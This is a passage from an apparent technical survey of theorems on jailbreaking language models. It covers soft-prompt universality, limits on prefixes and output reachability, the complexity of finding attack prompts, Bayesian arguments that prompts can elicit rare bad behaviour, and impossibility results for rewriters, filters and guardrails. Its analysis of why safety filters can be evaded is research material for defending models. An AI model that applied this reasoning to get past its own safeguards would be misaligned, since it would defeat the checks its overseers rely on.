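A result from August 2026 removes the special weights. Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, take a network with one softmax attention layer and random, untrained weights. They prove that a soft prompt can make it approximate any function from a broad class of continuous functions. Their starting point is a classical statistical method, the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, which predicts a function's value at x by averaging its known values at nearby points:

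$$\hat f(x)=\frac{\sum_i \exp\left(-\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2/2h^2\right)y_i}{\sum_i \exp\left(-\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2/2h^2\right)}$$

This already has the form of softmax attention. For each known point xᵢ with value yᵢ, Hsu and Lai solve a set of linear equations to find a prompt vector that has the right attention score and the right value under the given weights. The equations have a solution if the weight matrices satisfy a mild rank condition, which random Gaussian weights do with probability one. The query also attends to itself, which adds an unwanted term. Hsu and Lai make this term negligible by raising the scores of all the prompt vectors.

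The required prompt is much shorter here. For functions of limited steepness on a two-dimensional surface, making the prompt four times as long roughly halves the error bound. In eight dimensions, roughly halving the bound requires a prompt 32 times as long. The prompt vectors also have to get larger as the prompt gets longer.

Universality therefore comes from the choice of vectors and doesn't require special weights, at least in a network this small. But the network has no normalisation before its attention layer to limit the size of the vectors, and it outputs a number instead of text. An attacker restricted to tokens also can't choose vectors by solving the linear equations, because the solution will almost never be a token's embedding.

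### What a prefix cannot change

Prefixes have limits too, which follow from a short calculation. Suppose an attention head at a position with vector x would output o from the original text alone. If the prefix vectors together receive a share w of the attention, the output becomes

$$(1-w)\,o+w\,b(x),$$

where b(x) is the weighted average of the prefix's values. If three words of the original text had attention weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the prefix takes half of the attention, they now have 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. Their ratios stay the same. Petrov et al. (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, conclude that a prefix can bring out or combine skills a model already has, but can't teach it a task that needs a new pattern of attention over the text.

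This is consistent with the universality theorems, although the two seem to conflict. Petrov's doctoral thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation* (2025), explains that universality doesn't require any change in the attention over the text. In the formula, b(x) varies with x even though the prefix is fixed, and a prefix with enough vectors can make b(x) any continuous function of x.

The argument no longer works when two different texts have the same vector x at the position that matters, because b(x) is then the same for both. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* uses two examples with a shared token to prove that a given single layer cannot memorise some datasets, however long the prompt. For example, suppose the outputs for the two texts are the numbers 0 and 1, and a prefix has to change them to −1 and 2. A prefix can only move each output towards b(x). Moving 0 to −1 requires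 b(x) to be below −1, and moving 1 to 2 requires it to be above 2, so no prefix can do both, though either change is easy alone.

This limit doesn't help much against ordinary jailbreaks, because an attacker with one request in mind needs to change only one output. It matters more for an attacker who wants one prefix that works on many requests, but the proof covers only a single layer. In a deeper model, the prefix alters the vectors that reach the second layer, which can change how those vectors attend to each other.

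The limit on new skills also does little to prevent jailbreaks. A chat model that refuses to explain how to make a poison has usually learned the relevant chemistry, so the attacker is trying to bring out an existing skill. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, reach a related conclusion by treating a trained model as a Bayesian predictor that uses the prompt as evidence about which of its training tasks it has been given. For some target tasks, no prompt is enough, and the weights have to change.

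### Prompts as computer programs

Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, prove a universality theorem for real tokens. They build one transformer with a vocabulary of 23 tokens that can run any computer program written in its prompt. This property, called Turing completeness, means that for every computable function φ there is a finite prompt that makes the model compute φ(x) for every input x, however long. The prompt can't just list the answers, since there may be infinitely many inputs, and the model's finitely many weights can't store every function.

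The programs run on a simple imaginary machine with two endless tapes of zeros and ones. Each instruction makes the machine move along a tape, write a digit, stop, or jump to another instruction if the current digit has a particular value. A finite vocabulary can't have a separate token for every possible jump, so the prompt encodes the distance by repeating a plus or minus token.

The transformer executes the program by writing a log of what it does, one or more tokens per step. It has no other memory, so at every step it must work out from the log where it is on each tape and what the tape contains there. The position is the number of moves to the right minus the number of moves to the left. Call this s. Attention computes averages, so after i + 1 tokens it yields s/(i + 1), which changes with the length of the log even when the position doesn't. Qiu and colleagues fix this by having the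 model also compute 1/(i + 1), and then normalising the pair:

$$\left(\frac{s}{i+1},\,\frac{1}{i+1}\right)\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{(s,\,1)}{\sqrt{s^2+1}}$$

The length of the log cancels out. Two moments at the same tape position now have identical vectors, with an inner product of exactly 1, and any other pair has a smaller inner product. Attention can therefore find the moments when the machine visited the current cell. A small correction based on position breaks ties in favour of the earliest match.

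For a program that takes t steps on an ordinary Turing machine, the construction needs a log of O(t log t) tokens. The number of bits per value only has to grow with the logarithm of the sum of the input length and t.

The theorem relies on several idealisations. The model uses hard attention, so even a tiny lead in attention score is decisive. With softmax, a lead that shrinks as the log gets longer would eventually make almost no difference. The model also tests whether two numbers are equal using a normalisation that jumps at zero, which the small constant ε smooths out in real models. Most importantly, Qiu and colleagues set the weights by hand, so the theorem is an expressivity result and doesn't show that training would find those weights.

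The result also guarantees less about outputs than it may seem to. The model's raw output includes the log, and a separate program extracts the answer from between two marker tokens. After this step, every string of zeros and ones is reachable, because some program prints it. But the hand-built model contains no information except how to run programs. A prompt that makes it print a poison recipe has to contain the recipe in some form, so the attacker learns no more than they would from a model that repeats text.

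### How a prompt's influence fades

Softmax attention gives some weight to every token in the context. With a finite vocabulary, the embeddings are bounded, so the attention scores are bounded too, and no token can keep a large share of the attention as the text grows. Yu and colleagues use this to prove theorems about transformers with softmax attention and no layer normalisation.

If the answer is much longer than the prompt, the prompt hardly affects the answer's average log-probability per token. It may strongly influence the opening, but its effect fades over later tokens. This only weakly restricts suffix attacks, because they are only meant to force the opening, and each harmful token the model then writes becomes part of the context for the next.

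If a prompt much longer than the answer makes the model give a certain answer to one query, the model will give that answer nearly the same probability for any other query with the same length and last token. Yu and colleagues call this the "Prompt Dominating Answer Phenomenon". The theorem suggests that an operator's instructions could lose their influence if they are in the query and an attacker writes the long prompt. However, the required length depends on the transformer, and the theorem assumes that the prompt comes before the query, whereas operators usually put their instructions first.

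The same effect limits universality with tokens. Yu and colleagues construct queries for which no transformer can give every possible combination of answers if each combination must come from a single prompt, shared by all the queries, whose length is at most polynomial in the answer's length. They note that this doesn't contradict the earlier universality theorems, which use soft prompts or specially designed transformers such as the one that runs programs.

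Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, approached the question through control theory, the study of how to steer a system with a limited input signal. They call an output reachable from a given text if some added prompt makes the model produce it. For a single self-attention head, they prove an upper bound on the reachable outputs in terms of the singular values of its weight matrices, which measure how much each matrix can stretch a vector.

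A simplified version of the argument considers one position in the fixed text. Let y₀ be the attention output there without the attacker's tokens and y the output with them. Suppose the attacker adds k vectors no longer than M, that none of them can score higher than s, and that the exponentiated scores of the fixed text add up to D. The attacker's share of the attention, w, and the change in the output then satisfy

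$$w\le\frac{k\,e^{s}}{k\,e^{s}+D},\qquad \lVert y-y_0\rVert\le w\left(\lVert y_0\rVert+\sigma_V M\right),$$

where σ_V is the largest singular value of the value matrix. The query and key matrices limit s in the same way. If 100 fixed tokens all score 0, then D = 100, and ten attacker tokens that also score 0 get about 9% of the attention. If they can score 5, the limit is about 94%, and the bound excludes very little. It also covers only one attention head, so it doesn't identify any text that a complete model can't produce.

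Bhargava and colleagues also ran experiments on language models from 2023, including Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b. They searched for prompts of at most ten tokens that, when placed before a passage from Wikipedia, would make a chosen token the most likely continuation. For the token that actually came next in the article, they found such a prompt at least 97% of the time. For tokens that were already among the 75 most likely, they succeeded at least 85% of the time. In some cases, adding four or fewer tokens made one of the least likely continuations the most likely.

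These figures are lower bounds because the search can miss prompts that work. They also cover only a single token, which is much easier to steer than a paragraph, and these models had no safety training to overcome. The experiments still show that a low initial probability is poor evidence that a token is unreachable.

### Why different hidden states do not mean every output

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* proves that different prompts produce different vectors at the last position, often called hidden states. This holds for almost all random initial weights and after any finite number of ordinary training steps. For any two different prompts, the distance between their hidden states is a real-analytic function of the weights, which means that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of zero volume.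 Some weights give the two prompts different hidden states, so the second case applies, and gradient descent almost surely doesn't land on that set.

The researchers also compared the hidden states of 100,000 prompts in several trained models, about five billion pairs, and found no two that were identical. Someone could still create collisions deliberately, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding. The proof also doesn't cover models with rounded weights.

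Different hidden states can still lead to the same text. GPT-2 has about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts but only 50,257 possible next tokens, so an average next token corresponds to about 10⁴² prompts. Adding a large enough constant to the score of a refusal's first token would make greedy decoding choose that token for every prompt, even though the hidden states would remain as distinct as before.

The paper also presents an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its hidden states at every position. Because the state at a position depends only on the tokens up to that point, the algorithm can try each token in the vocabulary until one produces the matching state, then move to the next position. For a prompt of T tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, this takes at most T × V attempts. The algorithm starts from states that a real prompt produced. An attacker who instead makes up hidden states that lead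 to a harmful reply usually can't work backwards to a jailbreak, because no prompt matches those states.

### How hard it is to know whether any prompt works

A developer might want an algorithm that takes a model and a prohibited output and determines whether any prompt makes the model produce that output. Whether such an algorithm can exist depends on the limits placed on the prompt and on the model's arithmetic.

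With unlimited length and sufficient precision, no algorithm can always tell whether some input makes a model print a given output y. Suppose the operator supplies the program for the transformer that runs programs, and the attacker supplies only the program's input. An algorithm that could always tell whether some input makes this model print y could also determine whether any program ever stops, because the program could be modified to ignore its input and print y when it finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm solves this second problem, known as the halting problem.

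*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024) examines the complexity of such questions for encoders, which process a whole input without generating text. The paper leaves out models with a decoder, the part that generates text, mainly because their expressive power makes almost all problems of this kind undecidable. Proofs that a problem is hard for encoders also apply to models that combine an encoder with a decoder, since these include encoders as a special case.

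Fixed precision can make it decidable whether any prompt, of any length, leads to the prohibited output. Suppose each number has a fixed number of bits, the model has no position vectors, and attention adds up its terms from left to right. Each vector and each running sum then has finitely many possible values, so the model behaves like a finite automaton, a machine that reads the prompt one token at a time and is always in one of finitely many states. An algorithm can list all the states that some prompt reaches and check whether any of them leads to the prohibited output. The list is finite but would be far too long for any practical model.

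A length limit also makes the problem decidable, because one can try every prompt. This is not practical either. At a billion prompts per second, testing every ten-token prompt for GPT-2 would take about 10³⁰ years.

Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether a suitable prompt exists is NP-complete when the prompt's length is limited to a polynomial in the answer's length. This holds even for a single query and answer under greedy decoding. A problem is in NP if a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, and NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm solves all cases of an NP-complete problem quickly, so there is probably no fast general method for this one.

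The proof starts from 3-SAT, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. For each formula, Yu and colleagues build a vocabulary, a transformer and a task for which a successful prompt exists exactly when the formula has a solution, so finding such a prompt is at least as hard as solving 3-SAT.

An attacker who finds a working prompt can prove that it works by running the model once, but a developer who claims that no such prompt exists has no comparably short proof in general. NP-completeness concerns only the worst case, and the transformers in the proof encode logic puzzles, so a trained chatbot may be much easier to attack.

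## Proofs that do not depend on the transformer

Many of the proofs so far rely on particular parts of the transformer, such as the residual connection or softmax attention. Other researchers ignore the architecture and treat the model as a probability distribution over text, a function that gives each prompt a risk score, or a program. Their results apply to any architecture, but they require assumptions about the model's behaviour, the attacker's abilities or the form of the defence. Several of these results depend mostly on one such assumption.

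### Prompts as evidence

*Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wolf, Avnery and colleagues, 2023) proposed a framework called Behavior Expectation Bounds, in which every sentence has a score from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for some behaviour, such as politeness. A model's score is the average score of the sentences it produces.

The main assumption is that the model's distribution over text, P, is a mixture of an ill-behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

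$$P=\alpha P_-+(1-\alpha)P_+$$

The weight α is the ill-behaved component's share before the model receives any prompt. One motivation for treating the model as a mixture is that training data come from many sources, some toxic and some polite.

A prompt changes the weights according to Bayes' rule. After a prompt s, the odds in favour of the ill-behaved component are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

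Suppose each sentence of the prompt is 1.65 times as probable under P₋ as under P₊. Each sentence then supplies about 0.5 nats of evidence, the natural logarithm of 1.65. With α = 0.001, the odds of the ill-behaved component start at 1 to 999. The logarithm of 999 is 6.9, so it takes about 14 sentences to reach even odds. With α = 10⁻⁹, it takes about 42, so making the component a million times rarer only triples the length of the attack. In either case, ten sentences beyond even odds raise the odds to about 150 to 1.

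Wolf and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They assume that P₋ has an average score of at most some negative number γ after every prompt. They also assume that the two components are distinguishable, meaning that each further sentence sampled from P₋ supplies more than β nats on average. Some prompt of

$$\frac1\beta\left(\ln\frac1\alpha+\ln\frac1\varepsilon+\ln 4\right)$$

sentences then brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. With β = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, the last two terms add about 7 sentences to the figures above.

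The theorem doesn't apply if α is zero, because no amount of evidence can raise a weight of zero. Wolf and colleagues conclude that safety training must remove a behaviour altogether, since making it rarer still leaves the model open to attack.

α can be zero even in a model with a softmax output, which gives every string a positive probability. The mixture formula implies that P(s) is at least αP₋(s) for texts of every length, with the same α. Suppose a model always gives a bad sentence a thousandth of the probability that P₋ gives it, however many bad sentences came before. Ten in a row then have 10⁻³⁰ times their probability under P₋, and twenty have 10⁻⁶⁰ times, so no positive α works for every length. This model can produce a bad sentence after any prompt, but the theorem does not guarantee a prompt that makes one likely.

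The conclusion therefore depends on the model continuing a long enough run of bad text almost as readily as P₋ would. This assumption is plausible because language models tend to continue the patterns in their prompts, but only experiments on trained models can support it.

Distinguishability matters too, because the total evidence must not level off. If successive sentences supplied 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 nats and so on, the total would never exceed 1 nat, far short of the 6.9 needed in the first example. Wolf and colleagues show that the assumption can be relaxed to allow evidence per sentence that shrinks more slowly than this, as a power law.

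The theorem extends to some common defences. An operator's instructions count as evidence for the well-behaved component, so the length at which an attack is guaranteed to succeed grows roughly in proportion to the length of those instructions. In a conversation, the model's own refusals also count as evidence for that component. A developer can instead generate n replies and show only the best-behaved one, but this adds just ln(n)/β sentences to the attack length. With β = 0.5, a thousand replies add about 14 sentences.

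The experiments used Llama 2 13B chat, a model from 2023. Nobody knows how to extract the two components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy to be disagreeable and used it in place of P₋. They estimated that each sentence supplied about 20 nats. Prompts sampled from the copy made the original model disagreeable after a few sentences, roughly as the theory predicted, and a standard system prompt delayed this by about one sentence. In the version of the model without safety training, β was about five times smaller. They therefore conjectured that training on human feedback makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

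These results support the mechanism, at least for that model and with a substitute for the real component. But a model can become disagreeable without producing anything dangerous. The theorem also covers only the next sentence, while useful harmful instructions usually take many.

### An attacker who can shift the output distribution

*Mission Impossible* (Su, Kempe and Ullrich, 2024) divides a prompt into a concept, such as "tutorial on making a cake", and a query, such as "Tell me how to". The attacker can change the query but not the concept. For a harmful concept, the model has n possible answers, some harmful and some safe, and each query produces a probability distribution over them. A query counts as a jailbreak if the harmful answers have a total probability of at least p. The threshold p can be small because an attacker who asks 1/p times can expect about one harmful answer.

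Su and colleagues assume that safety training leaves the harmful answers possible and that few of the possible answers are irrelevant to the request. Plain softmax sampling leaves every string possible, including gibberish as well as harmful answers, so these assumptions fit truncated sampling better.

The attacker's power is also an assumption. By changing the query, the attacker can move the output distribution up to a distance ε towards the harmful region. Suppose there is one harmful answer and one safe answer, p is 0.1, and the model gives the harmful answer a probability of 0.02. The attacker must then shift at least 0.08 of the probability, so the attack can succeed if ε is 0.1 but not if it is 0.05. Su and colleagues do not derive ε from any property of language models, so for a given model, the value assumed for ε determines whether the attack can succeed.

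What their theorem adds is an estimate of how often a model lies within the attacker's reach. They treat training as a random draw from a distribution over possible models. The probability that the attacker can jailbreak the resulting model is at least

$$1-\gamma_s\left(1-\Phi(a_\varepsilon)\right),\qquad a_\varepsilon=a+\varepsilon\sqrt{n-1},$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution and a increases with the number of harmful answers.

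The term 1 − Φ(a_ε) estimates the share of all possible output distributions that the attacker cannot reach. This share is usually tiny when there are many possible answers. For example, with 1,000 answers, half of them harmful, a distribution chosen uniformly at random almost always gives the harmful answers a total probability close to one half.

The factor γₛ accounts for safety training by measuring how strongly it favours the out-of-reach region compared with a uniform random choice of model. If the region's share is 10⁻⁶ and γₛ is a million, the bound is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing. Safety training aims to concentrate the model in an extremely safe area, and Su and colleagues state that their result holds as long as training has not done so.

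They reply that developers can't write as many safe answers as there are ways to word harmful ones. But the number of wordings doesn't determine how likely a harmful answer is. A model can give 99.99% of its probability to a single refusal, even if there are a million ways to write a harmful answer.

Su and colleagues call their theorem "Jailbreak is unavoidable". Under their assumptions a model can't become perfectly safe, but it can become harder to attack, and they present a training method that makes jailbreaks less common. Standard training on human feedback penalises a model for drifting too far from an earlier version of itself, which helps preserve harmful answers to harmful prompts. Their method instead compares the model with the earlier version's response to a safer form of the prompt. The success rate, averaged over direct requests and ten kinds of attack, fell from 42% to 37%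 on one set of harmful requests and from 28% to 21% on another.

### Rewriting prompts before they reach the model

Some developers leave the model alone and put a program in front of it that rewrites dangerous prompts. Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, prove a limit on such rewriters. Let f(x) be a risk score for the model's behaviour on prompt x, with prompts below a threshold τ counting as safe. A rewriter D replaces x with D(x). The theorem states that D cannot have all of these properties:

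- It is continuous, so similar prompts lead to similar rewrites.
- It leaves every safe prompt unchanged.
- It brings the score of every prompt strictly below τ.

The theorem assumes that f is also continuous, that some prompts score below τ and others above it, and that the space of prompts is connected, meaning it is all in one piece.

Because the space is connected, there is a prompt z on the edge of the safe region that is not safe itself but has safe prompts arbitrarily close to it. Since f is continuous, f(z) must equal τ. The rewriter D is also continuous and leaves the nearby safe prompts unchanged, so D(z) = z and the score after rewriting is still at the threshold.

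Suppose prompts are numbers from 0 to 1, with f(x) = x and τ = 0.5. The rewriter leaves 0.4, 0.49 and 0.499 unchanged, so it must also leave 0.5 unchanged.

This single point shows very little. In the same example, the rewriter D(x) = min(x, 0.5) leaves safe prompts alone and sends every riskier prompt to 0.5. It fails the third condition, but it leaves no prompt above the threshold. If real harm begins only at 0.51, the defence is perfect for practical purposes. Bhatt and colleagues similarly recommend choosing τ so that the behaviour at the threshold is harmless, such as a polite refusal.

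Other arrangements of safe and unsafe prompts can cause more trouble. Suppose that prompts form a plane and the unsafe ones fill a disc surrounded by safe prompts. The rewriter must leave prompts on the disc's rim unchanged. By a close relative of Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous rewriter that does this must produce every unsafe prompt from some input. The trilemma does not take the safe region's shape into account, so it gives the same result for this case and the harmless one.

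Bhatt and colleagues obtain stronger results by limiting how fast f and D can change. Suppose f changes by at most L per unit of distance and D stretches distances by at most a factor of K. Then

$$f(D(x))\ge\tau-LK\,\mathrm{dist}(x,z).$$

With L = 2 and K = 1, a prompt 0.01 away from z still scores at least τ − 0.02 after rewriting. The rewriter can't make prompts near z much safer than the threshold, but it may bring their scores below it.

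A further version shows that some prompts stay above the threshold. Let ℓ be the largest change in score per unit of distance that the rewriter moves a prompt. A prompt at distance r from z can move at most (K + 1)r, so its score can fall by at most ℓ(K + 1)r. It therefore stays unsafe if

$$f(x)>\tau+\ell(K+1)r.$$

With ℓ = K = 1, this happens where the score exceeds the threshold by more than twice the distance from z. But ℓ depends on the rewriter as well as the model. If the rewriter moves prompts in the directions where the score falls fastest, ℓ can be as large as L, and then no prompt satisfies the condition. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that their result is empty in this case.

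Their own experiment shows how much the choice of rewriter matters. They measured risk scores for GPT-3.5 Turbo on a two-dimensional grid of prompt styles and filled 82 cells, of which 66 were unsafe. They simulated a rewriter that moved points almost at right angles to the direction in which risk fell. The theorem predicted that three cells would remain unsafe, and all three did. A different rewriter, which could move points up to eight grid steps towards safety but wasn't continuous, left no unsafe cells. Both rewriters only had to move points on the grid, not rewrite any text.

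Prompts made of tokens don't form a connected space, because no token string is arbitrarily close to another, so the trilemma doesn't apply to them directly. Bhatt and colleagues point out that one can always draw a continuous surface through a finite set of measured scores. But the edge point z may then lie between the measured prompts, where there may be no text anyone could type.

They also prove that, for a finite set of prompts, a rewriter that leaves safe prompts unchanged and makes every prompt safe must send at least two different prompts to the same result. If it turns an unsafe prompt u into a safe prompt s, it also leaves s unchanged, so both become s. This is hardly an obstacle, because a program that replaces every unsafe prompt with "Hello" meets both conditions, provided it can recognise unsafe prompts. The theorem does not address how to recognise them, which is the hard part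 in practice.

Bhatt and colleagues state that their results don't cover safety training, output filters, hard blocklists or human review. They verified their theorems with Lean, a program that checks every logical step. This makes mistakes in the deductions very unlikely but can't show that the assumptions describe real prompts.

### Undecidable content checks

A filter that judges content has to work out what a text means or does. If the text is a computer program, this can be impossible in general. Rice's theorem, which is related to the halting problem, states that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its input-output behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) apply the theorem to filters that try to block malicious code. They acknowledge that it does not technically apply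 to real systems, which have limited inputs and memory.

Glukhov and colleagues therefore prove a second result for texts of limited length. They define a text as forbidden if its recipient could recover forbidden content from it, and they assume that the filter has no access to the recipient's knowledge. Any text, even a weather report, could then carry a prearranged meaning, so the filter must permit everything or nothing. The result depends mostly on this definition of forbidden text. The proof also requires a model that can transform text in any way a user specifies, which they note may not hold. They conclude that developers should treat the problem as one of computer security and use measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

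*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a filter that must decide from a program's code whether to let it run. The paper distinguishes the mistake of running an unsafe program from the mistake of blocking a safe one, where a program is safe if it never performs a forbidden action. Running an unsafe program until it performs the forbidden action proves that it is unsafe. But no system of checkable proofs can certify every safe program without also certifying an unsafe one. For example, a program could search for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes and perform the forbidden action only if it finds one. This program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which has been an open question since 1742.

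A gatekeeper can still avoid every dangerous mistake by refusing any program it cannot prove safe, but it then also refuses some safe programs. Undecidability therefore rules out a filter that is always right, but not one that blocks everything harmful. Pérez-Acle also describes a less strict task, in which the gatekeeper must accept some programs, must refuse others and may do either with the rest. A checkable list can be good enough for this task even though it misclassifies some programs.

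With a time limit, all these questions become decidable, because the gatekeeper can run the program until the limit. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always correct must use nearly all of the allowed time on some programs. But simulations with 2.2 million random programs indicated that the difficulty comes from specially designed programs rather than typical ones. He describes the theorems as worst-case results that do not show that deployed systems fail.

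Undecidability is a minor concern for most jailbreaks. A harmful recipe is a finite text, and a filter can classify it without predicting what a program will do arbitrarily far into the future. Classifying it correctly may still be difficult for reasons other than Rice's theorem.

### Filters with less computing power than the model

Cryptography provides a different kind of limit, which applies even when a computer could find the correct answer with enough time. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) consider a prompt filter that runs significantly faster than the model it protects. They prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts for which no such filter can tell the two sources apart.

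The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, meaning problems that are quick to create but take a set amount of computation to solve, even for someone with many computers. This assumption is standard in cryptography, but no one has proved it. The proof also requires the filter to have less computing power than the model. Ball and colleagues defend this requirement by arguing that a filter as powerful as the model would be just as hard to make safe, and that a developer who had a safe one could use it in place of the model. A developer might still pay for a large filter, because recognising harmful requests is a narrower task than answering every kind of question.

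Two further theorems apply to any filter that runs in polynomial time, the usual definition of an efficient algorithm. Both assume a model that cooperates with the attacker, through either a shared secret key or a public key. The theorems would be a serious concern if someone had tampered with the model, but they don't describe ordinary jailbreaks.

A similar theorem applies to output filters. For every model, there is a second model and a definition of harm under which the second model's outputs are harmful, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's. This holds even for filters that use more computation than the model. However, the proof depends on a specially chosen definition of harm as well as a specially chosen second model. Ball and colleagues note that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. Their theorem is more relevant to outputs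 whose consequences are hard to foresee, such as a complex business plan that subtly discriminates against some clients.

These theorems all prove that such a model exists, not that existing models are like it. Ball and colleagues admit that the models they construct may be contrived. But they argue that artificial-looking weaknesses have often turned out to matter, citing a 2016 attack on Ethereum blockchain contracts that cost over $60 million. This is a good reason not to rely on a small filter as the only defence, particularly for a model from an untrusted source, but it does not show that any particular filter has failed.

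### Vassilev's argument from Gödel

In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced that its scientist Apostol Vassilev had proved that no finite set of guardrails is robust against all adversarial prompts. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the proof in May 2026. The preprint, Vassilev (2025), *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, builds on Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem, which states that any consistent, finitely specified set of rules capable of basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

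Vassilev uses a later version of the theorem, by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, about the length of computer programs. A policy blocks an infinite set of prompts. The proof uses statements of the form "every program that prints x is longer than n bits", where x is a blocked prompt and n is a number. For any given n, only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt, so the statement is true for infinitely many blocked prompts.

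Suppose a program searches through all possible proofs until it finds one showing that no program of n bits or fewer can print some blocked prompt, and then prints that prompt. The program needs about log₂ n bits to store n, plus a fixed amount of other code. If n is a million and the other code takes 10,000 bits, the program is about 10,020 bits long, but it would have printed a prompt that no program of a million bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so no such proof exists, even though the statement is true for infinitely many blocked prompts.

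Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, but this does not follow from the proof. The unprovable statement is about how long a program must be to print x, a prompt that the policy blocks. It is not about whether x is harmful or whether the guardrail will stop it. The proof also applies to a policy that blocks every prompt, where it still yields unprovable statements about program length even though no prompt gets through.

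The version for limited prompt lengths has a further problem. In one of its two cases, the statement about program length is false for every blocked prompt. Vassilev counts the lack of a proof as satisfying the theorem, although a sound checker should reject a false statement.

He also argues informally that language is endlessly ambiguous, so a finite list of rules will miss some ways of expressing a harmful request. This is plausible for a system that also has to answer a wide range of legitimate requests, and it agrees with experience, but it is not a theorem. The argument depends on that need to be useful, because a system that accepts only prompts from a short approved list also has finitely many rules, and new wordings can't get past it.

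Even a valid proof that every useful set of rules has a gap would not show how hard it is to find one. Encryption, for example, is secure because finding the key takes too long, even though a working key exists. Someone who tries every possible 128-bit key is certain to find the right one, but at a billion billion guesses per second this could take about ten trillion years.

Vassilev points out that his proof gives attackers no method for constructing prompts. In the NIST announcement, he recommends that developers keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails in response, and prepare to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. He says the aim is to make finding a new exploit take more resources than attackers have. Whether developers can achieve this for a particular model depends on how much work an attack takes, which researchers have to measure by attacking the model.

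## How a small transformer carries out logical inference

The theorems so far concern whether a harmful input exists, and most reveal little about how such an input would work inside the network. To study this, Xue and colleagues built a small transformer that follows rules stated in its prompt, and set its weights by hand so that they could trace every step of the computation. In their example of a jailbreak, a chatbot's operator has written "If the user asks about building bombs, tell them no", and the attacker wants the bomb instructions anyway. To define exactly what it means to break the rules, the paper first needs a definition of following them, which it takes from logic.

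### Horn rules and forward chaining

A proposition is a statement that is either true or false, such as "I have wool". A Horn rule has the form "if P and Q, then R", with any number of premises. The facts are the propositions known at the start, and inference means finding everything that follows from them.

Xue and colleagues illustrate this with four crafting recipes from the video game Minecraft. A sheep gives wool, wool gives string, a log gives a stick, and string and a stick together give a fishing rod. The player starts with a sheep and a log.

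In each round, forward chaining applies every rule whose premises are all known and adds the conclusions to the known propositions. The first round adds wool and a stick, the second adds string, and the third adds the fishing rod, which requires string. A fourth round would add nothing, so the procedure stops. The proof state is the set of propositions known after a given round. Known propositions stay known in this logic, so the player still has wool after making string.

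Each round applies all the applicable rules at once, so the rules don't need to be ordered. With n propositions, at most n rounds can add anything new.

A transformer works with vectors, so Xue and colleagues write a proof state as n zeros and ones. With the items in the order sheep, wool, string, log, stick, fishing rod, the starting state is (1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0). A rule is a pair of such vectors, α for the premises and β for the conclusions. The fishing-rod recipe has α = (0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0) and β = (0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1). If Γ is the set of rules, one round turns the state s into

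$$\mathrm{Apply}(s)=s\,\vee\bigvee\{\beta : (\alpha,\beta)\in\Gamma,\ \alpha\subseteq s\},$$

where ∨ means "or", entry by entry, and α ⊆ s means that s contains all the premises.

### Three properties of correct inference

A model that performs inference produces a sequence of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, starting from the facts. Xue and colleagues define three properties that such a sequence should have:

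- It is monotone if no fact is lost, so sₜ ⊆ sₜ₊₁.
- It is maximal if every applicable rule is applied, so α ⊆ sₜ implies β ⊆ sₜ₊₁ for every rule.
- It is sound if nothing underivable is added, so every proposition in sₜ₊₁ was already in sₜ or is a conclusion of a rule that applied to sₜ.

If the only rule is A→B and the current state is {A}, the correct next state is {A, B}. A model that outputs {B} drops a known fact, one that outputs {A} fails to apply the rule, and one that outputs {A, B, C} adds a fact that no rule supports. Each error violates exactly one of the three properties, so none of the properties is redundant.

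Soundness, monotonicity and maximality together allow only one possible sequence. Soundness means that sₜ₊₁ contains nothing outside Apply(sₜ). Monotonicity means that sₜ₊₁ contains all of sₜ, and maximality means that it contains the conclusions of every applicable rule, so it contains all of Apply(sₜ). Therefore sₜ₊₁ = Apply(sₜ). Conversely, forward chaining has all three properties by definition.

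Any deviation from forward chaining therefore violates at least one property, so the properties classify every possible error. In the chatbot example, a model that ignores the operator's rule about bombs violates maximality, because the rule applies but the refusal doesn't appear. The classification doesn't measure harm, and a model that loses an irrelevant fact commits a violation that may not matter.

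### Building one round out of attention

Xue and colleagues prove that a transformer with one layer and one attention head can perform forward chaining. For n propositions, its vectors have 2n entries and its feed-forward block has 8n hidden units. The weights contain only the procedure for applying rules, and the rules themselves are part of the input. The same weights therefore work for every set of rules and facts over those propositions, as long as the number of rules plus the number of rounds stays below a fixed limit N_max.

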